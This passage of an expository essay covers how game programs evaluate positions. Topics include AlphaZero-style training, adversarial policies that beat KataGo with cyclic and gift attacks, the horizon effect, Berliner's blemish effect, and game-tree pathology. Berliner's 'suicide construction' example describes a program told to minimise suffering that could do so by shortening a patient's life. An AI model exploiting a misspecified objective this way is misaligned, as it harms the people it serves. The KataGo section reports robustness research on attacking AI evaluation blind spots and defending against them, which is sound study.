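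Buro still chose the patterns, after many experiments on accuracy and speed. A statistical rule then determined which arrangements got their own weights, based partly on how often they appeared in the training positions. Leaving out rare arrangements avoids fitting a weight to a few chance results, but gives the program less specific information about unusual positions.

Errors on rare positions are hard to avoid when the weights are set by minimizing squared error over a training set. A position missing from the set adds nothing to the total, however badly the formula scores it. If a kind of position appears once in 10,000, a large error there barely changes the total, and the best fit may even include that error because it allows a small improvement on common positions. The resulting evaluation can be very accurate on average and still be wrong in the positions a particular opponent prefers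 to play.

### Learning from game results

AlphaZero removed the need to choose patterns as well. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) summarises how it works. A neural network takes the board as input and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. The program plays against itself, choosing moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time and uses the network to decide which to explore. Training adjusts the policy to match the moves the search favoured, and the value to predict who won. The improved network then plays the next games.

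Stockfish's evaluation network also gets its weights from training, but networks don't have to be trained on game results. Ju and colleagues mention a chess network that other researchers trained in 2024 on games annotated by Stockfish. A network trained on another program's evaluations learns to reproduce them, including the mistaken ones.

Predicting results removes much of the circularity in Samuel's method. AlphaZero's designers need not decide whether extra pieces are good, since the network can learn this from who wins. They still fix how the program records a result. If they recorded losses as wins, AlphaZero would learn to lose, just as Samuel's program would have learned give-away checkers.

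During a game, the program chooses moves using a network's estimate of the result. The network learns from positions that arise when the program plays against itself, and as the program improves, those games contain fewer of the strange positions that a weak player or a deliberate attacker might create. The network can therefore predict the results of its own games well and still misjudge a position that an amateur would understand.

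### The attacks on KataGo

This happened with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, which they called adversaries, specifically to beat KataGo. Each adversary started with a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's weights.

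When it was KataGo's turn in a position, the adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict the reply, whereas minimax assumes that the opponent will choose its best reply. The adversary could therefore choose a move that would lose to correct play if KataGo was likely to answer it incorrectly. Wang and colleagues made the training gradually harder, beginning with early, weak versions of KataGo and later letting KataGo search more.

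Wang and colleagues' first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won because KataGo ended games too early. Under the scoring rules that KataGo had trained with, an area surrounded by its stones earned it nothing if enemy stones remained inside. KataGo would pass without capturing those stones, the adversary would pass too, and the game would end with the adversary ahead. When Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the outcome, the same adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

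They trained a second adversary against this corrected version, and it found a more serious weakness. KataGo built a large ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, while the adversary surrounded the ring from outside and eventually captured it. This "cyclic" attack won all 1,048 games against the corrected KataGo when KataGo played without search. Against the original KataGo, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits (steps of the tree search) per move, which is enough search to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

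KataGo's value estimate was wrong. For most of a typical losing game, it put KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, then collapsed, often just one move before the ring was captured. KataGo uses this estimate to help select moves, so it was unlikely to choose a move that would save the ring while there was still time.

The adversary was a poor Go player in general and lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by creating positions that KataGo evaluated incorrectly. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Playing online, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot, including one in which he gave it a nine-stone head start. A professional with that head start would almost certainly beat any opponent.

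The cyclic attack also sometimes worked on programs that the adversary had never played. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a program that loses to amateurs would normally win almost no games against either. People have since used cyclic attacks by hand against both programs and several others.

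### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding the missing positions to its training by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the same attack.

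Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and tried two other defences. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because a defence that stops only known attacks would be of limited use. The table includes their main results and those of Wang and colleagues. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article about the research on the website of FAR.AI, the non-profit institute that led the work.

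| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 65,536 | 27% |
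| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. The win rate was higher against the December 2023 network than against the May 2023 one, for example, but perhaps only because the later adversary was better. Still, every defended program lost a substantial share of its games to a newly trained attack. The KataGo networks did so even when they searched far more than superhuman play requires. The new program in the last row is weaker, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

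Training on cyclic positions also did not protect KataGo against a different kind of mistake. KataGo unnecessarily gave up two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal, and KataGo lost a large area. Tseng and colleagues called this the gift attack. The adversary that used it won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and training the adversary took 6% as much computing as training that network. The adversary was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

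For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few games in a hundred to the adversaries it had trained against. They then trained a new adversary, starting from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. It still found a cyclic attack and won 81% of its games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended KataGo. The defence did help when KataGo searched more, and the same adversary won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits. But the adversary from the ninth round won 42% even at 65,536 visits.

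The successive attacks used rings of different sizes and shapes, with different arrangements of stones inside. A person who understands one of them can easily handle the others. KataGo learned to handle the versions in its training games but could not reliably handle the next one, as we would expect if it had learned to recognise particular arrangements but not the general fact that a ring of stones can be captured.

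The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of its three games against professionals, but a retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games, so the convolutional design cannot be the whole explanation.

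Ju and colleagues got a more encouraging result by combining the two designs. They tested their networks on positions from 24 games that used the cyclic attack. The attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against an ordinary convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. The average squared error of the value estimates on ring positions fell from 2.58 to 1.07. If the values run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, as is usual for such networks, a network that rated all these positions as even would have an error of 1, slightly better than the mixed network's. The test also used recorded games rather than an adversary trained against the new network, and Tseng and colleagues had already found that attacks that do not adapt are fairly easy to stop.

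Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the problem, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore attacks that neither side would detect. But the networks that Ju and colleagues tested had learned from a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one was still very vulnerable. Large rings may be rare in those games too, so replacing self-play with human games could leave the same gap in the training data.

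Training against a much wider range of attacks might close the gap, but finding those attacks takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

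## What deeper search does to a flawed evaluation

A deeper search can correct mistakes in an evaluation function. One extra ply was enough to find the smothered mate, and the cyclic attack beat KataGo less often when KataGo searched more. But a deeper search also reaches more positions that the evaluation function overrates, and minimax chooses the line with the best score even if that score is wrong. Extra search can therefore make a program play worse, and in some artificial games it does so consistently.

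### The horizon effect

*Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) named the *horizon effect*, the errors that occur because a program stops searching at some depth and evaluates the position it reaches. A loss one ply beyond that depth doesn't affect the score, so the program can raise its score by delaying the loss.

*Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974) illustrates this with a position in which White cannot avoid losing a bishop. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) gives the same moves in modern notation. The bishop is on a4, where a black pawn on b5 attacks it. If it retreats to b3, Black moves another pawn from c5 to c4 and traps it. White can take that pawn with the bishop, but Black recaptures, so White loses 3 points and gains 1.

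Suppose White's program searches three plies and then checks whether either side can win anything by capturing. The search finds Black's pawn move after the retreat and scores the retreat at −2. It then tries moving the pawn from e4 to e5, which attacks a black knight on f6. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and material is level, so the search selects taking the pawn on e5 as Black's reply. White then retreats the bishop to b3, which uses up the third ply. Black has no capture that wins the bishop, so the program scores this line at −1 and gives up the pawn.

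After Black takes the pawn, the program's search shows that the bishop is still in trouble. Berliner expected the program to delay the loss again by taking a bishop on d7 with White's rook, allowing a knight to recapture, and then retreating White's own bishop to b3. (With Shannon's values, this loses the same 2 points as giving up the bishop for a pawn, but a program that values a bishop slightly above 3 would choose it.) Black then moves the pawn to c4 anyway. White ends up 5 points worse off, when it could have lost only 2. Berliner had seen programs make such moves five or six times in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

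The program counts the material correctly at every step. The counts mislead it because it makes them just before the bishop is lost.

### Quiescence search

The standard remedy is *quiescence search*. When a program reaches its depth limit, it keeps looking at captures until neither side can gain from another one. In symbols, if f(P) is the score from the point of view of the player to move, the program replaces it with

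```
q(P) = max( f(P), max over captures c of −q(cP) )
```

where cP is the position after capture c. The player may stop and accept f(P) or make a capture, after which the opponent has the same choice. This is a way of applying Shannon's formula only to quiet positions.

A program can usually follow captures to the end because there are few of them. But the program in Berliner's example missed Black's pawn move to c4, despite its quiescence search, because the move is not a capture. Richard Greenblatt, who wrote a leading chess program of the late 1960s, had his program search two plies further whenever it found a new best line. This would have exposed the pawn move. But Berliner pointed out that the extra search catches only threats that take one move to carry out, and concluded that moving the horizon further away could not solve the problem.

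Programs can also try to gain an advantage too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White would like a knight on e5, but Black can drive it away at once with a pawn. A program that searches five plies considers exchanging a pair of pawns and a pair of rooks first, so that the knight reaches e5 on the last ply. Because the search stops before Black's pawn move, the program scores the knight as well placed and makes exchanges that achieve nothing.

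An opponent who knows about the effect can exploit it. In 1983 Friedel tested a commercial chess computer on a position in which White could take a trapped knight but would then lose to Black's pawns. Playing White, he moved his king away instead, leaving the knight to be taken later. The computer gave up two pawns, one after the other, to postpone losing the knight, and White escaped with a draw. Like the adversaries that beat KataGo, Friedel expected a particular mistake and chose a move that would have lost to correct play.

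Berliner wanted programs to use the same rules for selecting moves throughout the search, or to remember each threat they found and check for it again at the end. His program CAPS-II considered far fewer moves than the best programs of the time, which let it regularly search ten plies when they searched about five. It solved many tactical problems but played poorly in complete games. In a 1992 article quoted by the Chessprogramming Wiki, Marsland still described the horizon effect as "an unresolved defect of chess programs". Deeper search has made it much less common. Friedel gives an ending in which many early programs threw away a win by sacrificing four pawns to save a rook, and says that current programs find a forced mate there in a second or two.

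### The blemish effect

Berliner found similar behaviour in his backgammon program BKG, although its cause was unrelated to search depth. Backgammon has so many possible continuations that a program of the time had to rely mainly on its evaluation. *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG* describes how Berliner replaced the program's single weighted sum with separate formulas for different classes of position. BKG played better, but it had trouble at the boundaries between classes.

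*On the Construction of Evaluation Functions for Large Domains* (Berliner, 1979) uses the term *blemish effect* for what happens when a small change in the position causes a large jump in the score. The program will hurry to make the change if it raises the score and delay it if it lowers the score. In Berliner's chess example, a rule says that a king should be near a corner until the endgame and in the centre after that, and it treats the endgame as starting when material falls below a fixed amount. A program with its king in a corner may avoid exchanging pieces to stay above that amount, even though the endgame is coming anyway.

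Suppose a king in the corner is worth +0.5 pawns before the boundary and −0.5 after it. An even exchange of rooks that crosses the boundary then lowers the score by a full pawn, so the program would give up almost a pawn to avoid it. If the value instead falls evenly from +0.5 to −0.5 as the 78 points of material on a full board are captured, exchanging the rooks removes 10 points and lowers the score by only 10/78, or about 0.13 of a pawn.

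Deeper search does not remove the boundary between game phases, and it gives the program more ways to stay on the side that scores higher. Chess programmers still warn about this problem. The Chessprogramming Wiki's *Evaluation Discontinuity* describes programs that look for ways to switch or avoid switching phases when they should be improving their position.

Berliner also suspected that the blemish effect had hurt Samuel's checkers program. Some of Samuel's combined terms jumped from 0 to 1, and his signature tables reduced features with many possible values to as few as three. Berliner did not test this conjecture on Samuel's program.

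### The suicide construction

Multiplying two features together makes one matter more when the other is high, which a weighted sum cannot do, but the program may then be able to change the multiplier in a harmful way. Berliner's example is a program told to minimise suffering, defined as

```
S = I × D
```

where I is the intensity of pain and D is how long it lasts. The designer wants both to be low. But if the pain is severe and hard to relieve, the program can reduce S by shortening the patient's life. It may do this even if another term gives a large reward for staying alive, because the product can grow larger than that reward. Berliner called such a formula a *suicide construction*.

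The same thing could happen in chess if a designer multiplied a penalty for badly placed knights by the number of knights. If the penalty came to 4 points per knight while a knight was worth 3, the program would gain a point by giving a knight away.

Berliner's remedy was to write the evaluation as

```
V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + ... + AₙFₙ
```

Each F is a function of the features, and each A is a multiplier that the program cannot change much within a few moves. Berliner called most of these multipliers *application coefficients*. One of them might measure how far a chess game has progressed, based on how much material is left and how many pieces are still on their starting squares. As this coefficient changes, the king's highest-scoring position moves gradually towards the centre. Berliner found that a game needed only about six such coefficients, though it might have dozens of useful features.

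The program can also calculate a multiplier once, in the current position, and use that value for every position it considers. In the example about pain, it would use the patient's present life expectancy for every option, so shortening the patient's life would no longer reduce S. But the program would then ignore real changes in the multiplier during the search.

Berliner tested these ideas by comparing BKG 9.7, which used them, with BKG 8.0, which did not. On problems from a backgammon book, BKG 8.0 scored 45% on the 74 it could attempt, and BKG 9.7 scored 66% on all 77. When the two versions played each other, BKG 9.7 won 64% of the points, a large margin in a game with so much luck. But Berliner had also added new knowledge during eight more months of work. He thought the smoother formulas had made those additions possible, but he did not test the two changes separately.

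### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Deeper search can also hurt when the evaluation function has no boundary to exploit and its errors are purely random. Suppose each position offers two moves, and a program's evaluation function labels each position "won" or "lost" for White. The label is wrong 10% of the time, and the errors are independent. White is to move in a truly lost position, and the program searches two plies, so it evaluates four final positions, two after each of White's moves.

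Suppose first that each of White's moves leaves Black with one good reply and one blunder. One of the final positions is then lost for White and the other is won. Since Black chooses, the program counts White's move as winning only if both positions look won. This happens if it misjudges the lost position and judges the won one correctly, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. White needs only one move that looks winning, so the program misjudges the original position with probability

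```
1 − (1 − 0.09)² = 0.172
```

or 17.2%. If it had evaluated the position directly, without any search, it would have been wrong only 10% of the time.

Now suppose that both of Black's replies to either White move win, so all four final positions are lost for White. A move by White looks winning only if the program misjudges both of the positions that can follow it, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The chance of misjudging the original position is then 1 − 0.99², or 2.0%.

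The evaluation function is equally accurate whether sibling positions (those reached from the same position by different moves) have the same true value or different ones. When their values are the same, the program needs only one correct evaluation to avoid misjudging Black's reply. When their values differ, a single error can make a losing move look good, and because White picks the move that looks better, each error has another chance to affect the result.

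These errors do not affect White's result in a lost position, where every move loses against correct play. They do matter if White has one winning move and one losing move. If p is the chance that the winning move looks winning and q is the chance that the losing move does, and the program breaks ties at random, it chooses correctly with probability

```
½ + ½(p − q)
```

In a one-ply search, the winning move looks won for White with probability p = 0.9 and the losing move with probability q = 0.1, so the program chooses correctly 90% of the time. At two plies, p falls to 0.81 because the positions after both of Black's replies have to look won. If only one of Black's two replies to the losing move wins for Black, q is 0.09 and the program chooses correctly 86% of the time. If both win, q is 0.01 and the program chooses correctly 90% of the time.

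The table continues the calculation. In the middle column, any player who is winning has exactly one move that keeps the win. In the last column, only White's first move affects the result.

| Search depth | One winning move at each turn | First move decides the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 plies | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| 4 plies | 77.1% | 96.4% |
| 6 plies | 66.9% | 99.5% |

At ten plies, the figure in the middle column is 53%, barely better than a coin toss. This is *game-tree pathology*, which Dana Nau, D. F. Beal and Judea Pearl studied around 1980. In *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), Nau considered trees in which a winning player always has m moves that keep the win and n that lose it. He proved that as the search gets deeper, the chance of a correct decision approaches m/(m + n), the same as for a move chosen at random. This holds for almost every evaluation function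 with independent random errors of this kind and for all but finitely many choices of m and n, provided the search stops before the end of the game, where the program would know the exact results.

### Nau's board-splitting games

*Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) tests whether similarity between siblings prevents pathology. It uses a game Pearl invented, played on a board whose squares each contain 1 or −1. The first player divides the board vertically into equal sections, keeps one and discards the rest. The second player does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square is left. Its number determines the winner. The evaluation function is the proportion of remaining squares that favour the player who has just moved, a simple measure much like a disc count in Othello.

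In one version, Nau filled in every square independently. In the other, he gave each possible move a random value of +1 or −1 and filled in each square according to the total for the moves that led to it. Positions that share most of their earlier moves then tend to have similar values. He simulated 3,200 games for each setting and recorded how often minimax preferred a winning move to a losing one. These are the results with seven moves left:

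| Search depth | Independent squares, 2 sections | Independent squares, 5 sections | Related squares, 5 sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | 76.2% | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 plies | 76.9% | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 plies | 77.7% | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 plies | 79.7% | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 plies | 81.1% | 53.8% | 99.8% |

With independent squares, deeper search helped when there were two choices per move and hurt when there were five. With related squares, it helped in both cases. At six plies every figure is 100%, because the evaluation function makes no mistakes that close to the end of the game.

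Nau also proved a more general result about games with many choices per move. If the evaluation function is likely enough to give a position the maximum score, and the scores of sibling positions depend on each other only to a limited extent, then the deeper the program searches, the more likely it is to get the maximum score for every available move. It then has to choose at random. Neither version of the board-splitting game meets all the conditions, and only the version with independent squares meets the one about siblings.

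### Alternatives to minimax

Minimax treats estimated values as if they were exact. Pearl suggested treating them as probabilities of winning instead. A player who moves to a position wins only if none of the opponent's replies wins, so if the replies are independent, the chance of winning is

```
p(g) = product over replies g′ of (1 − p(g′))
```

Nau found that this product rule avoided pathology in the board-splitting games with independent squares and two choices. With 13 moves left, minimax's share of correct choices fell from 61.6% at one ply to 57.0% at nine, while the product rule's rose from 62.0% to 63.7%. With related squares, the two rules performed almost equally well.

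These better decisions did not produce many more wins. The two rules played each other in 3,200 ten-move games at each search depth, and the product rule won between 47.8% and 54.0% of the games at depths where the rules played differently. Nau explained that a player must make a series of correct moves to win, and the product rule had only a small advantage on most of those moves.

*An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax* (Nau, Purdom and Tzeng, 2013) reports further experiments from the 1980s. It argues that minimax suits a program whose estimates will not change later, while the product rule suits one that will play perfectly after its next move. Real programs are somewhere in between, so the paper also tests an intermediate rule. Each pair of rules played every board twice, with each rule moving first once, and the paper counts the boards on which one rule won both games. At a depth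 of eight plies on boards with independent squares, the intermediate rule won 236 of the 305 boards counted against minimax.

But minimax did better in another board-splitting game when the evaluation function suited that game. Nau and colleagues also cite one student's finding that minimax was markedly better in Othello, and another student's early results favouring the alternatives in a modified version of the board game Kalah. With the alternatives, every position affects the result, so alpha-beta pruning cannot skip any of them, and a program usually can't search as deeply in the same time.

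### Traps

Nau's theory leaves out games that can end early. A chess game may end in checkmate after 20 moves or continue for 100, whereas a board-splitting game always lasts the same number of moves. Pearl called early endings *traps*. According to Nau, Pearl showed that in one class of games, pathology occurs unless the evaluation error falls by more than half with each extra ply. When he added endings at random throughout the tree, the pathology disappeared. A deeper search finds more of these endings, and their values are exact.

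*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013) reports experiments, also from the 1980s, that tested this idea on the board-splitting game with 1s and 0s. The player who divides the board horizontally wins if the last square is a 1, and can guarantee this if the board contains a full row of 1s by keeping that row at every turn. A full column of 0s guarantees a win for the other player in the same way.

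An evaluation function that only counted 1s often scored such patterns below boards with more 1s in less useful places. Abramson added a rule that gave recognised wins and losses the highest and lowest scores. He then had one player search deeply against an opponent who used the same evaluation function but looked only at the next move. The new function removed the harm in every case where deeper search had hurt the player who counted 1s. In one game where deeper search had not hurt that player, a player who could see ten levels of a twelve-level tree won 66 of 100 games with the count and 90 with the new function.

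He tried only a few board sizes, with 100 games for each setting, and the patterns he chose favoured one player. Still, the result suggests that traps can help even if the game does not end early, as long as the program can detect that somebody has already won.

### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

Go programs such as KataGo use Monte Carlo tree search, which combines scores differently from minimax. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, showed that the most widely used version, UCT, can also make worse decisions when it searches more. At each step, UCT explores the move with the highest value of

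```
average score + c × √( log(visits to this position) / visits after this move )
```

The second part favours moves the program has tried less often, and a larger c spreads the search more evenly. The score of a move is the average of all the evaluations made after it.

Nguyen and Ramanujan created games with a *critical rate*, γ. A winning player always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each other move loses it with probability γ. If γ is 1, every other move loses the win, as in the middle column of the table with the 10% error rate. If γ is 0, no move loses it.

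Averaging can hide the right move even if the program evaluates every position perfectly. With γ = 1 and two moves per position, 100% of positions are won for White immediately after its winning move and 0% after its losing move. One ply later the figures are 100% and 50%, then 50% and 25%, then 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves with each ply. A program that explores all moves evenly spends more and more of its time on deep positions, where the percentages for the two moves are almost equal.

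Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this causes pathology when γ = 1 and c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), where N is the number of positions searched. For a search of 1,000 positions, that threshold is about 8,500, which is very large when scores lie between −1 and 1. But in their experiments, pathology often appeared at much lower values of c. They tested 500 games for each setting, with between 10 and 100,000 search steps and error patterns taken from Stockfish's evaluations. With γ = 1, UCT became less accurate with more search at every setting they tried. With γ = 0.9, whether it did so depended on the number of moves and the value of c, and with γ = 0.5 it almost never did. Minimax was also prone to pathology in these games, particularly when γ was 0.7 or more.

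The experiments used artificial games, and UCT showed few signs of pathology even in Pearl's board-splitting game, so the results do not show that KataGo suffers from it.

### Why deeper search helps in chess

Programmers have repeatedly found that chess programs play better when they search deeper. Part of the explanation is that sibling positions, which are reached by different moves from the same position, tend to be similar in value. Most moves change the position only slightly, so a player who is a rook ahead is usually still a rook ahead after any of several reasonable moves.

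In an estimated 40–50% of chess positions, however, more than nine-tenths of the alternative moves change the winner. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated these critical rates from samples of about 20,000 positions, using 20-ply Stockfish searches to decide who was winning. They probably overstate the danger, because they counted even a drop from slightly above zero to slightly below it as losing a won game, though many positions with such scores are probably draws. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the success of deep search to similarity alone.

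Chess also has many traps, and a deeper search finds more checkmates. It finds more captures too, which are nearly as useful. Many bad moves lose because they leave a piece under threat, and once the search reaches the capture, even a simple material count shows the mistake. Many errors in a chess evaluation therefore disappear within a few plies, so the errors are less like the random 10% in the worked example.

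According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, later work by Nau and others found that pathology was strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between nearby positions, and evaluation functions with few possible scores. It occurred in certain chess subgames and some versions of Kalah, but was not widespread in real games. Chess has many moves per position, but its evaluation functions use fine-grained scores.

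Deeper search helps much less when an error affects all the final positions in the same way. If the program's errors on the four positions in the worked example all came from misjudging one shared feature, it would label all four correctly or all four incorrectly, and it would misjudge the original position 10% of the time at either depth. Petrosian's rook sacrifice poses this problem for a program that counts material, and the cyclic attack poses it for KataGo, whose network misjudged the ring of stones in one position after another.

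## Stating principles of play that counts leave out

When deeper search cannot correct an evaluation function, the designer has to change what the function measures. Strong players often know what is missing, but they express it as advice. A *principle of play*, such as trading pieces when ahead, is advice that holds under stated conditions.

To use a count of pieces, a program needs only a number and the assumption that more is better. The advice to trade pieces when ahead rests on a further idea, that an opponent with fewer pieces has fewer ways to resist the same lead. The difference in pieces doesn't capture this, because a checkers player with 8 pieces against 7 is one ahead, and still one ahead after trades leave 4 against 3.

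Samuel calculated piece advantage so that his checkers program favoured trades when it was ahead and avoided them when it was behind. A ratio of the two sides' piece counts has this effect. The trades above raise the leader's ratio from 8/7 (1.14) to 4/3 (1.33) and lower the other side's from 7/8 (0.88) to 3/4 (0.75).

The ratio favours trades when a player is ahead but leaves out the reason for trading, which players need to recognise exceptions. A program that maximises the ratio would trade down to two knights against a bare king, but a chess player should usually refuse because that ending is a draw.

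### A sense of direction

In checkers, a piece that reaches the far row becomes a king and can move backwards as well as forwards. Two kings beat one from almost any arrangement, but an early version of Samuel's program had trouble finishing such games. This version learned by storing positions it had met, together with their minimax scores, and looking them up in later games. Once it had stored the endings with two kings against one, nearly all of them had a winning score. Every move then scored as a win, though perhaps only one made progress, and the scores gave the program no way to pick out that move.

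Shannon's exact function f has the same limitation. A machine that always moves to a position worth +1 never gives up a win, but it may never complete one unless a rule limits how long it can play without making progress.

Samuel's solution was to reduce the size of a score slightly each time the program passed it back by one ply:

```
new score = s − d   if s is positive
new score = s + d   if s is negative
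```

Suppose a win is worth 1,000 and d is 1. A win five plies away scores 995 and one fifteen plies away scores 985, so the program takes the shorter route. If it is losing, a loss five plies away scores −995 and one fifteen plies away scores −985, so it takes the longer route, which gives the opponent more chances to make a mistake.

The deduction for each ply, d, has to be small. Suppose a piece is worth 100, and the program can win one piece in two plies or two pieces in twelve. The scores are 100 − 2d and 200 − 12d, so the program chooses to win only one piece if d is more than 10.

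Samuel called this a sense of direction, and reported that several early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked it. But it only helps a program choose between wins it has already found. The version with stored positions could usually win once it was a piece ahead. After 28 games, the version that learned its own weights still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner (a corner with two playable squares, where a lone king can hold out). Samuel thought stored positions were most useful when a move's results were long delayed or a position called for specialised technique.

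### Principles that apply only part of the time

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had another explanation for why the checkers programs of the time were clumsy at finishing games. He wrote in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that most of them used the same strategy throughout the game. This works for much of a checkers game because the pieces have similar values. But when the board is nearly empty, the main problem is getting pieces into position, and a strategy designed for direct attack is less relevant.

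He suggested that a program could learn a second policy for positions where the opponent has few pieces left. Chess would also need a separate policy for the opening, because the pieces start with little room to move and bringing them out is a problem in itself.

Wiener did not analyse any games, and Samuel's account suggests that the weakness may have been narrower than Wiener thought. The version of Samuel's program that learned its own weights usually won quickly once it was a piece ahead, though it had trouble with two kings against one. Changing policy at a fixed number of pieces could also cause the blemish effect that Berliner later described.

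Some of Samuel's terms already had conditions built in. One gave credit for guarding two squares on the back row, which helps stop the opponent from getting a king, but only while the opponent had no kings. Another recorded whether a side could move into a double corner, but only when that side was behind and had no more than the equivalent of two kings left. Samuel's measure of undenied mobility counted the squares a side could move to, excluding those where the opponent could capture the arriving piece without losing one in return.

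Samuel wrote that he could not program some concepts checkers experts appeared to use, because he had been unable to define them. He did not name these concepts, so it is hard to know whether he lacked the right feature, the right condition or something else. He had also tried several ways of scoring positions without the usual checkers concepts, and none had worked.

### Iago's measures of mobility and stability

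Othello players try to keep their freedom to move and to own discs that the opponent can never flip. Rosenbloom turned both principles into numbers in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program*. For move number n, his program Iago scored a position as

```
E(n) × edge stability + 36 × interior stability
  + M(n) × current mobility + 99 × potential mobility

E(n) = 312 + 6.24n
M(n) = 50 + 2n   up to move 25
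M(n) = 75 + n    after move 25
```

Each of the four measures runs from −1,000 to 1,000. The multipliers E and M make some principles matter more as the game goes on. Between moves 10 and 40, E rises from about 374 to 562 and M from 70 to 115. Edge stability has by far the largest multiplier, so a clear advantage on the edges outweighs everything else.

For current mobility, Iago gave a player two points for each square that only that player could move to and one for each square open to both, on the assumption that each player had an even chance of getting a shared square. Suppose Black can move to six squares and White to five, with three of them shared. Black gets 2 × 3 + 3 = 9 points and White gets 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. Instead of taking the difference, Rosenbloom used a formula that turns these totals into a score of 111 in Black's favour.

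A player with few moves now may have many later, so Iago also measured potential mobility. It counted the opponent's discs next to empty squares, the empty squares next to the opponent's discs, and the number of adjacent pairs these discs and squares formed. A program called Reversi Challenger scored poorly on these measures because it built a wall of discs along the top of its position. The wall left it no moves in the top half of the board until Iago broke through, and Iago won 60 to 3.

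But a legal move also requires one of the player's own discs at the other end of the line, and Iago had no measure for this. Rosenbloom discovered how much it mattered when he tried to improve the edge evaluation. Iago took edge squares too readily, so he made a less greedy version that played the edges better. The change caused more problems than it solved, because the extra edge discs had supplied the line ends Iago needed for legal moves, making up for a gap in another measure.

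Iago nearly lost to Aldaron, the runner-up at Santa Cruz, because its evaluation counted bad moves as assets. The evaluation stayed positive through move 40, then fell sharply when the search reached the forced loss of a corner. Aldaron could have won 34–30 until it made a mistake on move 59. Rosenbloom considered searching below each available move to judge it, but doing this at the end of every line of search would have taken too long. He planned instead to add a second count that left out moves that immediately gave up a corner, similar to Samuel's undenied mobility.

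Iago stored an edge-stability value for each of the 6,561 arrangements of an edge. Rosenbloom's algorithm started from full edges, where every disc is stable, and worked backwards by removing discs and estimating which moves each player could make. A disc next to a corner was initially worth 1,200 if it was stable and −25 if the opponent could flip it at once.

The table treated the four edges as independent, although each corner belongs to two of them. Rosenbloom added a correction for discs on X-squares. It estimated how likely the opponent was to use such a disc to reach the corner and how much that would hurt the disc's owner. The correction should have treated the loss of the corner as certain when the opponent could take it immediately, but Rosenbloom forgot to have the program check for this.

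Even with the correction, Iago could misjudge a corner that was dangerous to take. Rosenbloom constructed a position in which White could take a corner at any time, but doing so would let Black take the other three sides. Iago rated the edges as strongly favouring White for as long as White left the corner empty. It made the same kind of error when analysing Cerf's win over Mimura in the 1980 world championship. On moves 39 and 41, Cerf invited Mimura to take the corner at h1. Iago badly misjudged both moves because the harm to Mimura's top edge lay beyond its search.

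### From advice to a procedure in Hearts

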